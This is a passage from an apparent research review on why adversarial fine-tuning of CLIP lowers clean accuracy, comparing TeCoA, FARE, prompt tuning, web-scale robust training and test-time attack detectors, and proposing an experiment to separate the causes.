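Fine-tuning without any attack lowered clean accuracy by 5.2 points on average, 40% of the drop with TeCoA. On Cars the drop was as large as TeCoA's, while on DTD there was none. The small, blurry training images may explain part of this, since they lack the detail needed to tell car models apart.

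These figures are rough, with margins of error of four to six points, because Wang and colleagues probably tested only a few hundred images per dataset. Their scores on Pets and DTD are multiples of 1/256, and those on Cars and Flowers are multiples of 1/512. For both TeCoA and PMG-AFT, they also print the same score for Cars as for the tumour dataset PCAM. The printed averages are consistent with the PCAM score being the mistaken one, so the Cars scores are probably correct.

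PMG-AFT's small loss of clean accuracy has not been replicated as well. Wang and colleagues found an average loss of 4.3 points, but Malik, Aremu and colleagues found a loss of 20.9 points in tests on twelve datasets. PMG-AFT's lead over TeCoA in clean accuracy was 8.7 points in the first study and 2.5 in the second.

### Captions that no longer fit

A fine-tuned encoder might still separate car models well but produce embeddings that no longer match the old captions. Fitting a new classifier to those embeddings should then restore accuracy.

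In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) compared ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks after training them further on twelve datasets, including Aircraft, Cars, Pets, Flowers, DTD and Caltech101. They tried training only a new final layer and training the whole network. The robust networks were less accurate on ImageNet but usually matched or beat the ordinary ones on the new datasets, so training on attacked images doesn't destroy the features that fine-grained classes need. But Salman and colleagues measured clean accuracy after training on labelled images, so their result doesn't show that the final classifiers were robust. Their networks also weren't trained on captions, so the result doesn't show whether adversarial training damages what a model has learned from captions.

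Adversarial prompt tuning (APT) is more relevant to CLIP. In *One Prompt Word Is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2024) freeze both encoders and learn the caption's word vectors from a few labelled images per class, which they attack during training. They report that one learned word raised average clean accuracy by 13 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 8.5 points, compared with handwritten captions.

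Sheng and colleagues added APT to their TeCoA-trained ViT-B/32, apparently with four images per class. Clean accuracy rose from 33.4% to 40.2% on average, with the image encoder unchanged:

| | Caltech101 | Pets | Cars | Flowers | Aircraft | DTD | EuroSAT | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 79.3 | 66.9 | 10.2 | 30.8 | 6.6 | 24.5 | 14.5 | 34.6 |
| TeCoA with APT | 81.4 | 66.7 | 20.8 | 42.5 | 5.2 | 35.2 | 29.3 | 40.2 |
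| Plain CLIP | 91.4 | 85.1 | 60.1 | 64.0 | 18.1 | 43.0 | 35.8 | 61.6 |

Learned captions recovered 6.8 of the 24.0 points that TeCoA had lost, and 9.4 of 16.1 with ResNet-50 at 1/255. Not all of this gain reverses damage from TeCoA, because learned captions improve plain CLIP too. The comparison lacks a control that gives plain CLIP captions learned from the same four images. On Cars, TeCoA with APT is still 39 points below plain CLIP, so poor captions are unlikely to be the main problem there.

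APT failed without a robust encoder, reaching only 5.8% clean accuracy and 1.3% robust accuracy on plain ViT-B/32 at 4/255. The attacker can move plain CLIP's image embeddings so far that no caption wording can classify them correctly, and training on such images ruined the captions for clean images too.

### Robust training from the start

If narrow data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy, training on attacked images from the whole web should help. There is also a theoretical reason to expect this. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a simple problem in which learning a robust classifier takes far more examples than learning an accurate one.

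Fine-tuning uses far less data than CLIP's original training. Two epochs of ImageNet come to about 2.6 million image presentations, one for every 5,000 in the original training. Schlarmann and colleagues estimate that their fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the original training compute, even with ten attack steps per image.

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model called DeltaCLIP from scratch on attacked images, using web-scale data. Malik, Naseer and Khan compared the large version, trained on DataComp-1B, with a FARE model fine-tuned at 4/255. Average accuracy under attack across the eight-dataset suite was 49.9% for DeltaCLIP and 25.9% for FARE. The attack evidently used each model's own weights, since FARE scored a similar 24.4% when Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it directly on seven of the suite's datasets.

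DeltaCLIP's clean accuracy must be at least as high as its worst-case robust accuracy of 49.9%, which is already close to the 54.0% that FARE averages on *clean* images from those seven datasets. A larger and broader training set therefore seems to raise both accuracies, which favours Yang and colleagues' view. However, part of the gain may come from DataComp-1B being better data. An ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on it averages 76.1% on clean images from the suite, seven points more than OpenAI's version. DeltaCLIP's robust accuracy is also 26 points below this ordinary model's clean accuracy.

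### Intervening only on suspicious images

Some test-time defences leave CLIP unchanged and correct an image only when a detector suspects an attack. With a perfect detector, clean accuracy would equal plain CLIP's. With a real one, the cost depends on false alarms. If the detector flags a share f of the clean images that CLIP gets right, and the correction spoils a share s of those, the system loses

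Acc₀ · f · s

where Acc₀ is plain CLIP's clean accuracy. Corrections can also repair some of CLIP's mistakes, which offsets a little of the loss.

Malik, Aremu and colleagues report false alarms for each dataset. Their first detector uses only the relative increase in embedding drift from weak to stronger noise. Their second also checks whether CLIP's class probabilities change after a mild alteration. "Left alone" is the share of correctly classified clean images that the detector did not flag.

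| Dataset | Plain CLIP, clean | Left alone, drift only | Accuracy, drift only | Left alone, both signals | Accuracy, both signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 85.7 | 94.9 | 85.3 | 99.0 | 85.4 |
| Pets | 87.4 | 32.5 | 80.4 | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| Cars | 52.1 | 46.6 | 45.2 | 89.9 | 49.8 |
| Flowers | 65.4 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 98.1 | 64.9 |
| Aircraft | 20.1 | 47.9 | 14.5 | 92.5 | 19.3 |
| DTD | 40.6 | 72.9 | 35.3 | 95.4 | 39.6 |
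| EuroSAT | 42.6 | 85.9 | 37.1 | 96.2 | 41.0 |

Drift alone is a poor detector on Pets, Cars and Aircraft, where it flagged more than half of the clean images that CLIP classified correctly. For every 100 images wrongly flagged, the system lost a net 12 correct answers on Pets and 53 on Aircraft. The loss is presumably larger on Aircraft because the correct variant scores only slightly higher than the next one, so a small shift can reverse their order.

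The second detector reduces the loss to about two points or less on every dataset in the table. The choice of threshold still involves a trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.6 raised average robust accuracy at 1/255 from 55.3% to 59.6% but reduced clean accuracy from 66.2% to 64.5%.

That is a much better tradeoff than fine-tuning offers, but the robust scores come from attacks on plain CLIP, so they don't help answer the theoretical question. The detector, the correction and CLIP together form a single classifier that maps images to labels, so the theorems still apply. Building a detector that preserves clean accuracy and catches every harmful image within the perturbation budget would amount to solving the original problem.

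Letting a system reject suspicious images doesn't avoid the problem either. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows how to turn a robust detector at ε into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2. The detector must accept and correctly label a clean image, and reject or correctly label everything within ε of it. Given an attacked image, the new classifier searches within ε/2 for any image the detector accepts and uses that image's label. The search succeeds because the clean original is within ε/2, and the label is right because any image it finds is within ε of the original. The search could take impossibly long, but the classifier still exists, so a theorem ruling out robust classifiers at ε/2 also rules out such detectors at ε.

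### An experiment to separate the causes

Existing comparisons each change one factor, but on different backbones and datasets. A single grid could separate the effects of robustness, narrow data and lost captions. Starting from the same ViT-B/32, researchers would vary three things:

- the training budget: 0, 1/255 or 4/255
- the training images: TinyImageNet, ImageNet or a sample of web images, with the same number of updates for each
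- the objective: TeCoA or FARE

TeCoA would need something in place of class labels for the web images, such as their original captions. FARE needs no run at budget 0 because its loss is already zero for the original model. That leaves 15 models to train. Based on Wang and colleagues' timings, ten epochs of TeCoA on TinyImageNet would take about an hour and a half on two graphics cards, so training all 15 would take about a day with two attack steps, or several days with ten.

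Each model, along with plain CLIP, would then be tested on the eight datasets twice, once with the usual captions and once with a linear classifier fitted to its embeddings of each dataset's clean training images. A loss of clean accuracy at budget 0 comes from fine-tuning on that data, not from robustness. A loss that appears with captions but disappears with the linear classifier comes from lost alignment with the text. The best estimate of the loss due to robustness itself is the part that remains with the linear classifier and broad training data and grows with the budget. The robust scores should come from direct attacks on each complete model, including its linear classifier.

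Even this would measure the loss of clean accuracy only for fine-tuning. To learn whether the loss persists at scale, someone would have to train two models from scratch on the same web data, one with attacks and one without, and compare their clean accuracy on each dataset. With ten attack steps per image, training the robust model would take about eleven times as much computation.
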